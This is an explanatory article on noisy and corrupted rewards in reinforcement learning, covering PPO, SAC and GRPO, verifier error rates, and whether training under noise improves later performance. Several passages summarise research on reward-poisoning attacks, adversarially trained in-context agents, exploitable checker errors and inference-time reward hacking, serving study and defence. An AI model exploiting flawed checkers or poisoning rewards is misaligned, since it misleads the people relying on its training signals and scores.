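# Noisy rewards during and after training in reinforcement learning: does training under noise improve later performance?

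## What is reward noise, and which agents are being compared?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A designer decides what earns reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more. The reward often contains errors, for example because a sensor misreads a speed, two people rate the same behaviour differently, or a program that marks mathematics answers rejects a correct one. Researchers call such errors reward noise, and use the terms perturbed or corrupted rewards to include deliberate tampering as well.

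In some experiments, agents trained on noisy rewards later scored higher on the true reward than agents trained on correct rewards, although one would expect them to do worse. These gains appear only in some settings, and researchers disagree about their cause.

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tentatively report a gain for a simulated running robot in *Robust Gymnasium*. Wang, Liu and Li (2020) had earlier found a similar effect in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, where noisy rewards plus a correction method led to better performance than the true rewards in some runs. They called this surprising and conjectured that the noise and the correction together added exploration. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) reports that a simulated swimmer did better with one type of noisy feedback than with optimal feedback, and attributes this to regularisation, which keeps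 a network from fitting its training signal too closely. That result is based on three runs per noise level. By contrast, *MDP Playground* (2019), a testbed of small artificial environments, shows performance falling gradually as reward noise rises. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), language models trained against wrong reference answers scored 8 to 10 points lower on mathematics tests than models trained on clean data.

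### The learning loop

A simulated robot shows how the parts fit together. In Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, a two-dimensional body with nine parts has to run forwards as fast as it can. Twenty times per simulated second the agent receives a state, 17 numbers that give the positions and velocities of the body parts. It responds with an action: six torques, each between −1 and 1, for the thighs, shins and feet. The simulator moves the body and returns a reward,

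$$r_t = \frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} - 0.1\,\lVert a_t \rVert^2,$$

which is the forward speed minus a charge for effort. A cheetah running at 5 metres per second with all six torques at their limits would earn 5 − 0.6 = 4.4 for that step. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, whatever the robot does.

The policy is the rule by which the agent picks its action, usually a neural network that takes in the state and gives a probability to each possible action. The return is the sum of rewards over the episode, so a steady 4.4 per step makes 4,400. Many algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The value function gives the return that the agent can expect from a state if it keeps to its policy π:

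$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1} \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big].$$

A Q-function is the same thing for a state and a first action taken together.

The reward affects the policy only through the learning algorithm, which uses it to change the network's parameters. The reward is not one of the 17 numbers the policy reads when it chooses its torques. The effect of reward noise on the policy therefore depends on how the algorithm uses the noisy reward.

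### What the algorithms do with a reward

PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, lets the current policy act for a fixed number of steps and then compares each outcome with what the agent expected, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) set out in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The expectation comes from a value function that the agent learns alongside the policy. For a single step the difference is

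$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and PPO adds up these differences over later steps, with shrinking weights, to estimate the action's advantage. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push an action's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction, for example 20%. Reward noise enters twice, through the advantages and through the targets from which the value function learns. It does not linger as data, because PPO goes through each batch a few times and then collects a fresh one. Clipping should also limit how far one misleading batch can drag the policy. Even with accurate rewards it matters a great deal: on seven simulated robots, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping at 20% and −0.39 with no limit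 on the update.

Soft actor-critic (SAC), as described in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), stores each state, action, reward and next state in a replay pool and samples from the pool repeatedly. Two Q-functions, called critics, learn to predict the stored reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and the policy shifts towards actions for which the lower of the two estimates is high. SAC also adds a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy's actions, weighted by a parameter called the temperature. It has five networks by the count in *SACn* (2025): the policy, the two critics, and a slowly averaged copy of each critic that helps supply the learning targets. If noise enters when the agent collects the data, a wrong reward stays in the pool with the same error each time the algorithm samples it. Doubling every reward leaves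 the best policy unchanged in a problem without an entropy bonus, but in SAC it halves the relative weight of entropy unless the temperature doubles too, which is one reason Haarnoja and colleagues made the temperature adjust automatically. TD3, another standard algorithm for simulated control, also reuses old data and has two critics, but its policy is deterministic.

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training a language model with rewards from a program instead of a learned model of human preferences. The language model is the policy. It writes a response to, say, a mathematics problem, and the program checks the final answer and gives a binary reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

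*Tulu 3* used PPO for this, but much of the later work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and drops the value function, which for a language model means a second network of comparable size. In its place the algorithm samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and scores each against the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

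When the only reward comes at the end of the response, every token of response $i$ receives this same advantage. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model comes to resemble "the answers marked as correct", which can include wrong answers when the reward is noisy.

In a group of eight responses, two of them right, an accurate checker gives the right ones an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If the checker accepts one wrong response by mistake, all eight advantages change. That response rises from −0.58 to +1.29, the two right ones fall from +1.73 to +1.29, and the other five fall to −0.77. The effect is worse on a hard problem where all eight responses are wrong. An accurate checker then gives eight equal rewards, and the group does not push the model in any direction. One mistaken acceptance gives a wrong answer +2.65, the largest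 advantage possible in a group of eight.

### Kinds of perturbed reward

The agent observes a perturbed reward $\tilde r_t$ in place of the true reward $r_t$. In the cheetah example, the perturbation changes the reported reward but not the cheetah's speed. The learning algorithm has no access to $r_t$, so it uses $\tilde r_t$ wherever the formulas above have a reward.

The mildest kind is additive zero-mean noise, $\tilde r_t = r_t + \varepsilon_t$, where the error $\varepsilon_t$ averages to zero, as with draws from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Physical sensors are the usual source. Haarnoja and colleagues taught a four-legged robot to walk by rewarding its forward speed, which a motion-capture system estimated, so any error in the estimate became an error in the reward. Wang and colleagues mention that temperature and lighting disturb a robot's sensors. Zero-mean errors largely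 cancel over an episode. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step would typically change the cheetah's 1,000-step return, which is in the thousands, by about 3. But the error of a sensor that always reads high does not average out.

Random rescaling multiplies the reward by a varying factor, $\tilde r_t = c_t r_t$. Human raters can introduce this noise because two people can agree on which behaviour is better but use different parts of the scale. Wang and colleagues note that human instructors can give a learning agent drastically different feedback. A positive factor preserves the reward's sign but changes the size of the learning signal. In GRPO, a factor shared by a whole group has no effect because dividing by the standard deviation removes it.

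When a reward has only two values, noise flips it from one to the other. The false positive rate is how often a wrong outcome earns the reward, and the false negative rate is how often a right outcome does not. For rewards with more levels, Wang and colleagues use a confusion matrix, a table giving the probability of observing each level for each true level. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of RLVR, cites measurements of automatic checkers on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If the flips are random, the fraction of the true signal that remains is J, which is one minus the sum of the two rates. J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for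 the judge.

But that condition often fails. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" every time the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi call an error random only if, given the true reward, it does not depend on the question or the response, and systematic otherwise. One checker in their survey accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more, and some language-model judges approved a response that was just a single colon. A systematic error is exploitable if the policy can learn to produce responses that trigger it. A robot can face the same problem if its speed sensor reads high only in certain postures.

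Noise can also change form before it reaches the agent. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, the noise is in the feedback used to train a reward model, a separate network that gives the agent its rewards. Random mistakes in the feedback become fixed errors in the rewards for particular states and actions, rather than a new random error at each step.

In adversarial corruption, an attacker changes the reward deliberately. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who changes $r_t$ into $r_t + \delta_t$, with a cap on the size of $\delta_t$, to force a chosen policy on the agent. Its real-world example is the chatbot Tay, which a group of Twitter users deliberately taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks. An adaptive attacker also follows the agent's progress. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid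 RIS* (2026), a paper on the control of wireless networks, models an attacker who waits until the agent is doing well and then reverses the sign of the reward or multiplies it by a factor below one. The arithmetic is the same as in a flip or a rescaling, but the harm comes from the timing, because the agent learns that its best actions are bad.

Noise in the agent's observations is a separate subject from reward noise, although papers often treat the two together. *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes tests in which agents trained with randomly blanked observations. At one noise rate, the average score rose from 1,686 to 2,106 on HalfCheetah and fell from 1,470 to 283 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Scores varied widely between runs in both cases. These results concern the policy's input, so they are not evidence about noisy rewards.

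### Four conditions and the comparisons between them

Rewards can be clean or noisy while the agent learns, and clean or noisy when someone evaluates the frozen policy after training, which gives four cases.

| | Clean reward at test | Noisy reward at test |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean reward in training** | Ordinary agent, true score | Ordinary agent, corrupted score |
| **Noisy reward in training** | Noise-trained agent, true score | Noise-trained agent, corrupted score |

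The claim at issue concerns the left-hand column. It compares an agent trained on noisy rewards with one trained on clean rewards, both evaluated by the true reward. A fair comparison requires the same algorithm, settings and amount of training for both agents. It also requires several runs of each with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's randomness, because runs that differ only in the seed can produce very different results.

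Comparing the cells in a row instead shows how noise affects the score of a fixed policy. Suppose a language model gets 60% of its problems right. With the error rates above, the rule-based checker would report about 54% and the judge about 64% for the same answers. The right-hand column is relevant to whether noisy training prepares an agent for later noise.

The comparison most likely to mislead is between an agent trained and scored on clean rewards and one trained and scored on noisy rewards, because both the agent and the way it is measured change. Many learning curves make this comparison, since they plot the rewards that the agent received during training. *MDP Playground* avoids the problem by reporting separate evaluation runs beside the training scores. Experiment labels can also mislead. In the "in-training" setting of Gu and colleagues, the disturbance is present during both training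 and testing.

Some of the best-known results use a baseline that is not in the table, the model before any reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Such a large gain from random rewards is strange enough to need an explanation, but it is still nearly 8 points smaller than the gain from correct rewards.

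## What can reward noise do once training is over, and does noisy training prepare an agent for it?

### Frozen policies

When training stops, the policy's parameters θ stay fixed, and each action depends only on the current state. The probability that the agent passes through a particular sequence of states and actions is then

$$p(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots)=\rho(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

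where ρ gives the probability of each starting state and T, the transition function, the probability of each next state. The formula contains no reward. Someone could add noise to the reported reward, reverse its sign or switch it off, and the cheetah would run exactly as before. With the same seed, its torques would match to the last digit. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, suggest that this is why most research on reward tampering deals with the training phase.

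The measured score does change, though independent errors of about 0.1 per step move it by only the 3 points or so mentioned earlier. The variances of such errors add up over the episode, so with a standard deviation of σ per step, the total error after n steps has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{n}=0.1\times\sqrt{1000}\approx 3.2 .$$

This is less than 0.1% of a cheetah's return of 4,400. Averaging over ten test episodes reduces it to 1 point.

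By contrast, a speed sensor that always reads 0.1 too high adds 100 points to every episode's score. Sign flips also shift the average score. If the reported reward has the wrong sign on a random 10% of steps, the expected score drops from 4,400 to 3,520, although the robot covers the same distance.

Noisy training therefore cannot make this kind of policy more robust to reward noise at test time, because the policy does not respond to that noise. If a noise-trained cheetah scored 4,600 and a clean-trained one 4,400 in a test with zero-mean reward noise, the gap in a clean test would be the same to within a few points. The same applies to the running robot of Gu and colleagues, which received disturbed rewards in both training and testing, provided that its policy did not change during the test.

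### Systems that still use the reward

The argument fails if some part of the deployed system still uses the reward. The clearest example is an agent that keeps learning, because a wrong reward changes its parameters as it would in training. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained PPO on a visual navigation task for 100 episodes before measuring its performance. It averaged 123.5 points per episode with correct rewards and 83.5 when an attacker could alter 40% of them.

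Some policies take a desired return as an input. The Decision Transformer, for example, learns from recorded episodes to predict the action taken, given the state and the sum of rewards still to come. After training, the user sets a target return, and the program subtracts the reward received from it after every step (*Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, 2026). Errors in the rewards therefore carry over into the remaining target. If the cheetah's speed sensor reads 1 metre per second too high, the remaining target is 500 points too low after 500 steps.

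This matters because the policy's behaviour follows the target. In the original *Decision Transformer* (2021) experiments, the agent's return on HalfCheetah matched the requested return almost perfectly over a wide range. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), too low a target may make the agent imitate mediocre episodes, and too high a target can take the model outside its training data. A biased sensor could therefore do real harm, whereas the 3 points from small independent errors should hardly matter.

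Noise can also enter after the policy has generated its outputs. Many language-model systems sample several responses and return the one that a scorer rates highest, a method called best-of-N sampling. The model and the distribution it samples from stay the same, but the scorer's errors affect which response the user receives.

The effect of increasing N depends on the kind of error. *T1* (2025) analyses a toy case in which a model is right half the time and a verifier errs at random. It proves that, for any N of at least 2, a verifier that rejects wrong answers more reliably gives a better chance of returning a right one. Extra samples never reduce accuracy in this case, but it eventually levels off. If the language-model judge from Gupta and Joshi's survey, which accepted about a third of wrong answers, made its errors at random, and the system chose at random between equal scores, accuracy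 would rise from 50% with one sample to 63% with two and 71% with eight. It would then stay at about 71%, because 29% of the accepted answers would be wrong however many there were.

Real scorers can do worse than that. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled answers to school mathematics problems from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and used a reward model to choose among them. As the number of samples grew, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Random errors would have produced a plateau, so the decline suggests that the reward model's errors were systematic. The more responses the system samples, the more likely it is to find an odd one that the reward model greatly overrates.

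Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. They prove that, under certain conditions on the scores, the true quality of the chosen response rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once as N grows.

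Yu and colleagues address this problem by changing only the scorer. They lower a response's score more the more it differs from the language model's typical responses, and accuracy at 512 samples rises to 81.1%. Researchers face a milder form of the same problem when they use a noisy test score to pick the best of many saved versions of a policy.

### Agents that read their past rewards

In-context reinforcement learning is one more exception, and here training on corrupted rewards can prepare an agent for later corruption. The agent is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It adapts to a new task by reading a record of its own earlier states, actions and rewards, with no change to its parameters. Its policy is $\pi_\theta(a\mid D,s)$, where D is the record and θ is the parameters. Although θ is frozen, the rewards in D are part of the input, so a false reward can change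 the next action.

Sasnauskas and colleagues studied the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a design from 2023. During training, the network receives a current state and a record of interactions with a randomly drawn task, and learns to predict the best action. An oracle that knows the task supplies that action. At test time, the network starts a new task with an empty record, and in this study it added each step to the record as it acted.

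In the attack, the agent receives the attacker's reward instead of the true one with probability ε at each step. The attacker tries to minimize the agent's true return and incurs a penalty if its changes exceed a budget B.

The simplest task is a bandit, a choice between five arms that each give a noisy reward with a mean between 0 and 1. The agent has 500 pulls. The attacker chooses one shift for each arm, and the budget B limits the length of the vector of the five shifts. The main experiments used B = 3 and ε = 0.4, so an attacker who used the whole budget on the best arm could subtract 3 from its reward on 40% of pulls. This would lower the arm's average by 1.2, enough to make it look like the worst.

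Sasnauskas and colleagues produced the adversarially trained version, AT-DPT, by training the network together with 200 attackers, one per task. In each of 20 rounds, the attackers learned to do more damage, and the network learned to predict the best arm from the poisoned records. The oracle still supplied the answers the network learned from, so the corrupted rewards were in the network's input but never in its training signal, unlike in PPO or GRPO, where the reward is the training signal.

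Performance in the bandit is measured by regret, the true reward an agent loses by not always pulling the best arm. An agent that pulled arms at random would lose about 167 over the 500 pulls. Without an attack, DPT's regret was 11.5 and AT-DPT's was 13.0. With attackers trained against each of them, DPT's regret rose to 59.4 and AT-DPT's to 24.2. To keep the test fair, AT-DPT faced attackers from separate training runs.

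Regret rose more for classical bandit algorithms, which learn each task from scratch. It went from 8.7 to 94.3 for Thompson sampling, which chooses each arm in proportion to how likely it seems to be the best, and from 16.0 to 88.1 for the upper confidence bound algorithm, which favours arms that are either good or little explored. Versions of these two algorithms designed for corrupted rewards still had regrets of 92.5 and 82.5, even after tuning. AT-DPT also kept its regret between 24 and 30 against attackers trained against these other algorithms.

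The researchers repeated the comparison on three further tasks:

- In the linear bandit, the rewards of ten arms depend on shared features.
- Darkroom2 is a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent knows only its own position and has to find the better of two goals. One goal pays 1 per step and the other 2.
- In Miniworld, the agent navigates a three-dimensional room from small images and has to find which of four coloured boxes gives a reward.

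The table gives the results of Sasnauskas and colleagues with 40% of steps open to tampering. All scores use the true reward.

| Task and measure | Agent | Clean rewards | Random shifts | Attacker trained against this agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, regret (lower is better) | DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| | AT-DPT | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Linear bandit, regret (lower is better) | DPT | 3.4 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
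| | AT-DPT | 3.9 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Darkroom2, reward (higher is better) | DPT | 306.8 | 266.2 | 143.5 |
| | AT-DPT | 267.4 | 258.2 | 242.2 |
| Miniworld, reward (higher is better) | DPT | 110.0 | 102.7 | 70.2 |
| | AT-DPT | 112.7 | 108.6 | 104.8 |

The last column shows a large benefit in all four tasks. One episode in Darkroom2 illustrates how the agent acquired this benefit. An attacker added 1 to the reward at the better goal, so the agent observed a reward of 3, which had never occurred in its original training. The agent then settled in a spot with a low reward. After the next round of training, it ignored the same attack.

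Sasnauskas and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to prior knowledge. A network that has trained on many bandits can discount a reward of −2 as implausible, whereas Thompson sampling would count it like any other. The results for a weaker attack fit this explanation, because small shifts are harder to tell from ordinary rewards. With an attack budget of 1 in both training and testing, AT-DPT's regret was 29.3 and DPT's was 35.0 against the same attacker, a much smaller gap than with a budget of 3.

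The preparation is also narrow. In the tests with random shifts, AT-DPT did not beat DPT by more than the margin of error in any of the four tasks. These shifts are drawn once and then stay fixed, so they are not zero-mean noise at every step. In the bandit, even a version trained on random shifts gained little when tested on them. At ε = 0.2 its regret was 21.0, compared with 22.3 for DPT, and the uncertainty on each figure is close to or larger than that gap. Against a learned attacker, training on random shifts did reduce regret, from 33.0 to 24.1, but training against learned attackers reduced it to 17.8.

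An adaptive attacker can undo much of the benefit. When the attacker was a transformer that adjusted to the agent's behaviour, the AT-DPT trained on simpler attackers had a regret of 88, little better than DPT's 98. Training against the adaptive attacker cut this to 37. But it appeared to raise regret with clean rewards, from about 12 for DPT to 21, although that figure varied a lot between runs.

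None of this supports the claim that noisy training improves performance when rewards are clean. With clean rewards, AT-DPT was slightly worse than DPT in the bandit task and 13% worse in Darkroom2, and the differences in the other two tasks were within the margin of error.

Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested errors in the training signal by replacing the oracle's answer with the second-best arm on a random 30% of steps. AT-DPT's regret rose from 13.0 to 25.9 with clean rewards and from 24.2 to 41.2 under attack. Corrupted rewards in the input taught this network to resist corruption, but wrong answers in its training signal made it worse with and without an attack.

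### Noise in the rest of the environment

Noise in observations or dynamics does affect an ordinary frozen policy. If an observation is wrong, the policy receives a different state, and if the dynamics are noisy, the same action can lead to a different state. It therefore makes sense to ask whether training prepares the agent for these kinds of noise. Noisy dynamics can also be harder to learn from than noisy rewards. In *MDP Playground*, random transitions at a rate of only 0.02 clearly slowed learning, while agents could still make progress under reward noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the rewards themselves.

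Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found many cases in which an agent did better if it trained in conditions different from those in which it was tested. They built 60 variants of simplified versions of the Atari games PacMan, Pong and Breakout. In some variants they added Gaussian noise to the table of transition probabilities, so that the game occasionally jumped to a state that its rules would not normally allow. They left the rules for rewards unchanged. They then compared two agents in the noisy game, one trained in that game and one trained in the version without noise.

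The agents learned by Q-learning or SARSA, two classical methods that store a value for each pair of state and action in a table. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 500 agents. In PacMan, the agent trained without noise scored higher at both noise levels, with both learning methods and two different exploration rules. In Pong and Breakout it did as well or better. The effect also appeared when the test game differed in a more natural way, for example when PacMan's ghosts could teleport. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but with 500 agents per condition even a small difference would be significant. Bono and colleagues report consistent results for DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, but they consider it an open question whether the effect extends to deep reinforcement learning in general.

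There were exceptions, which Bono and colleagues attribute to differences in exploration. They measured the share of state-action pairs that only one of the two agents had tried, and it was higher on average in the games where the noise-trained agent won. Clean training therefore seems to fail when it leaves out situations that come up in the noisy game. The evidence for this is not very strong, because the correlations between the difference in exploration and the difference in score are only 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong. Their positive sign also contradicts the explanation under the paper's own definitions, though this may just be a slip.

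The explanation also does not account for why the agent trained without noise does better when both agents explore the same situations. It likely does better because random jumps make each experience less informative, so the noise-trained agent learns less from its 1,000 episodes. With unlimited practice, an agent that trains in the test game should be hard to beat there.

In the indoor-training experiments, noise changed which states the agents visited, but both agents received accurate rewards. The study also measured performance in the noisy game, whereas the claim about noisy rewards concerns a clean test. The indoor-training effect is still sometimes relevant to reward noise by analogy, since noisy rewards also make each experience less informative.

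Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, found the opposite with language models. Training with noise improved performance in noisy tests and, to a lesser extent, in clean ones. Their method, NoisyAgent, trains a model to carry out tasks such as processing a shop customer's return by talking to a simulated user and calling software tools. The noise consists of vague, contradictory or rambling requests from the user, and of tool replies that are error messages or are incomplete, misleading or padded with irrelevant detail.

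The model makes many attempts at each task, and the method adds noise to at most half of them. As in GRPO, each attempt is scored relative to its group's average, but clean and noisy attempts form separate groups so that the model is not penalised for getting a harder version of the task. Training starts without noise. The noise becomes more frequent and severe only once the success rate on noisy attempts is within 5 percentage points of the rate on clean ones.

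Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and tested them in six domains. Compared with the same underlying algorithm without noise, NoisyAgent raised the success rate by an average of 4.2 percentage points in noisy tests and 1.5 points in clean ones. The gains in clean tests ranged from 0.5 to 3 points, and some rest on very few cases. For food delivery, the smaller model went from 21.25% to 22.25%, which is four more successes in 400 attempts. Any one of these gains could be due to chance. It is more persuasive that all twelve comparisons favored NoisyAgent, although the six results for each model are not independent.

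The effect of noisy training depends heavily on how the noise is introduced. When Chen and colleagues applied noise to every attempt, the smaller model succeeded on 14.75% of delivery tasks in the clean test and 13.25% in the noisy one. Before any training it had scored 13.75% and 11.75%, so training had helped little. Training without noise gave 21.25% and 16%, so applying noise to every attempt was worse than using none, even as preparation for a noisy test.

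Chen and colleagues suggest that moderate noise works by making tasks harder and more varied, so that the model learns to recover from errors and resolve ambiguities. This explanation does not apply to noisy rewards. NoisyAgent leaves the goal of each task unchanged so that the noise does not produce misleading rewards. When a tool returns an error, the model has to deal with a new situation, and its reward still depends on whether it completed the task. A noisy reward does not give the model a new situation to deal with, and it can credit a failed attempt as a success.

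## What should noisy rewards do to learning in theory?

### Zero-mean noise

In theory, zero-mean noise slows learning down but leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose the agent observes $\tilde r_t = r_t + \varepsilon_t$, and the error $\varepsilon_t$ averages to zero in every state and for every action. For any policy π, the expected return is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \tilde r_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]+\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\varepsilon_t]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

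If reward errors average zero for every state and action, every policy keeps its expected return, so the best policy is still the best. This holds even if the size of the errors varies. For example, a speed sensor can be less precise at high speed, as long as it does not read too high or too low on average at any speed.

The noise does make it harder to find out which policy is best. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, work out the cost for an agent that chooses between two actions. The rewards of both actions follow Gaussian distributions with the same known variance σ², and their means differ by Δ. To pick the better action with an error probability of at most δ, the agent needs on average about

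$$\frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

trials when δ is small, and no algorithm can do better. With a gap of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, this comes to about 24 trials if the standard deviation is 0.1 and about 2,400 if it is 1. Doubling the standard deviation or halving the gap makes the task four times as expensive.

The variance in this formula includes the randomness of the environment. Independent noise adds to that variance, so it has little effect when the rewards already vary much more for other reasons. For more than two actions with rewards between 0 and 1, *Variance-Dependent Best Arm Identification* (2021) gives roughly σ²/Δ² + 1/Δ trials per action, ignoring logarithmic factors. Once the variance σ² is smaller than the gap Δ, the second term is larger and removing more noise saves few trials.

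When an agent learns a value function, its learning target in every state is the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Independent reward noise adds its full variance to that target. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this variance by averaging rewards. The mean of N rewards observed for the same transition has 1/N of the noise variance of a single reward. For large problems, they train a network to predict the reward, and the agent learns from the predictions.

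They tested this with PPO on four simulated robots, with ten seeds each. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.4, the reward network raised the score by an average of 176%, as a share of the gap between a random policy and the better of two ordinary agents. Without noise it lowered the score by 8%, so the gains most likely came from removing noise. HalfCheetah gained 39% even at a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise that small barely changes the measured return of a whole episode, but the learning algorithm has to detect the effects of single actions, which are also very small.

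With unlimited data, an agent trained on zero-mean noise can at best match one trained on clean rewards. Real training stops after a fixed number of steps, and a neural network can settle on a mediocre policy. Noise could help in such cases by changing how the agent learns, for example which actions it tries. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) describes a related effect, in which adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but affects how quickly the agent finds it. A negative constant makes the network's initial value estimates too optimistic, so untried actions look attractive, while a positive constant makes the agent more cautious.

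Any benefit of this kind should depend on the algorithm and the training budget. It should also shrink if the clean-trained agent gets more training or explores better.

### Random flips and the meaning of J

Flips of a binary reward do not average to zero. Let $f_+$ be the false positive rate and $f_-$ the false negative rate, and suppose that the flips depend on nothing but the true reward. A wrong outcome then earns $f_+$ on average, and a right one earns $1-f_-$. Both cases fit one formula:

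$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = f_+ + (1-f_+-f_-)\,r = f_+ + J\,r .$$

On average, the noise multiplies the true reward by J and adds a constant, $f_+$. With both error rates at 0.2, J is 0.6, and the average observed reward is 0.2 for a wrong outcome and 0.8 for a right one. J is also called Youden's index, a 1950 measure of how well a test tells two groups apart.

When J is above zero, right outcomes earn more than wrong ones on average. When J is zero, they earn the same on average, and the reward contains no information about correctness. A coin toss and a checker that accepts every answer both have a J of zero. When J is below zero, wrong outcomes earn more on average, so an agent that maximises the observed reward learns to favour them.

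In GRPO the constant drops out because the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. If the model answers a problem correctly with probability p, the average observed reward is $f_+ + Jp$. Subtracting it leaves an average of $J(1-p)$ for a right response and $-Jp$ for a wrong one, which is exactly J times what an accurate checker would give. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the expected update also shrinks by exactly J in Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. In standard GRPO, the factor is

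$$J\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)},\quad \tilde\sigma=\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)},\quad \mu=f_++Jp,$$

where σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and observed rewards.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow these updates over a whole training run. They treat the probability of a wrong answer, w, as a quantity that changes smoothly over time t:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2,$$

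where η is the learning rate. The sign of J decides the direction. Above zero, w falls towards 0 however noisy the checker is. Below zero, it rises towards 1. At zero there is no systematic change, although a real model would still drift because its groups are finite. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate": as long as J is positive, noise affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

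Late in training with an accurate checker, w shrinks in proportion to 1/t², so reducing the remaining errors by a factor of 100 takes ten times as many steps. With any false negatives, w shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, and the same reduction takes 100 times as many steps. The rates differ because of the division by the standard deviation. When nearly all answers are right, an accurate checker gives nearly identical rewards, and dividing by their small standard deviation amplifies the effect of the few mistakes on learning. False negatives keep the standard deviation high. In a training run of fixed length, this slowdown would look like a lower final accuracy.

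The model also has to produce a right answer at least occasionally, or the update has nothing to reinforce. The basic equation leaves out the KL penalty, a common term that lowers the objective as the model moves away from its starting point. When El Mansouri and colleagues include it, the result changes, and training on noisy rewards with a fixed penalty ends at a strictly lower accuracy. Noise weakens the reward signal while the penalty stays the same, so the trained model stays closer to the original.

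How much noise lowers the final success rate depends on the weight of the KL penalty. For a model that starts with a 20% success rate on a problem and a checker with both error rates at 0.2, the formula gives a final success rate of 68% with clean rewards and 45% with noisy ones when the weight is 1. When the weight is 0.1, both figures are nearly 100%. The KL penalty therefore cannot explain every lasting loss from noise. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that the accuracy gap from noise persisted in small language models even when they generated many more responses per problem.

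### When a positive J is not enough

The constant matters when the policy can influence how many rewards it receives. Suppose an agent can reach a goal in two steps, which pay 0 and then 1 and end the episode, or wander for ten steps and earn nothing. With both error rates at 0.2, the expected observed totals are

$$\text{goal: } 0.2+0.8=1.0,\qquad \text{wandering: } 10\times 0.2=2.0 .$$

An agent that maximises the noisy reward should therefore wander, even though J is 0.6. An episode with n steps and a true total of R has an expected observed total of $f_+n + JR$, so in this example wandering has the higher expected observed total once it lasts more than five steps. If the agent could wander forever, discounting would favour reaching the goal only with a discount factor below 0.75, far below the usual 0.99.

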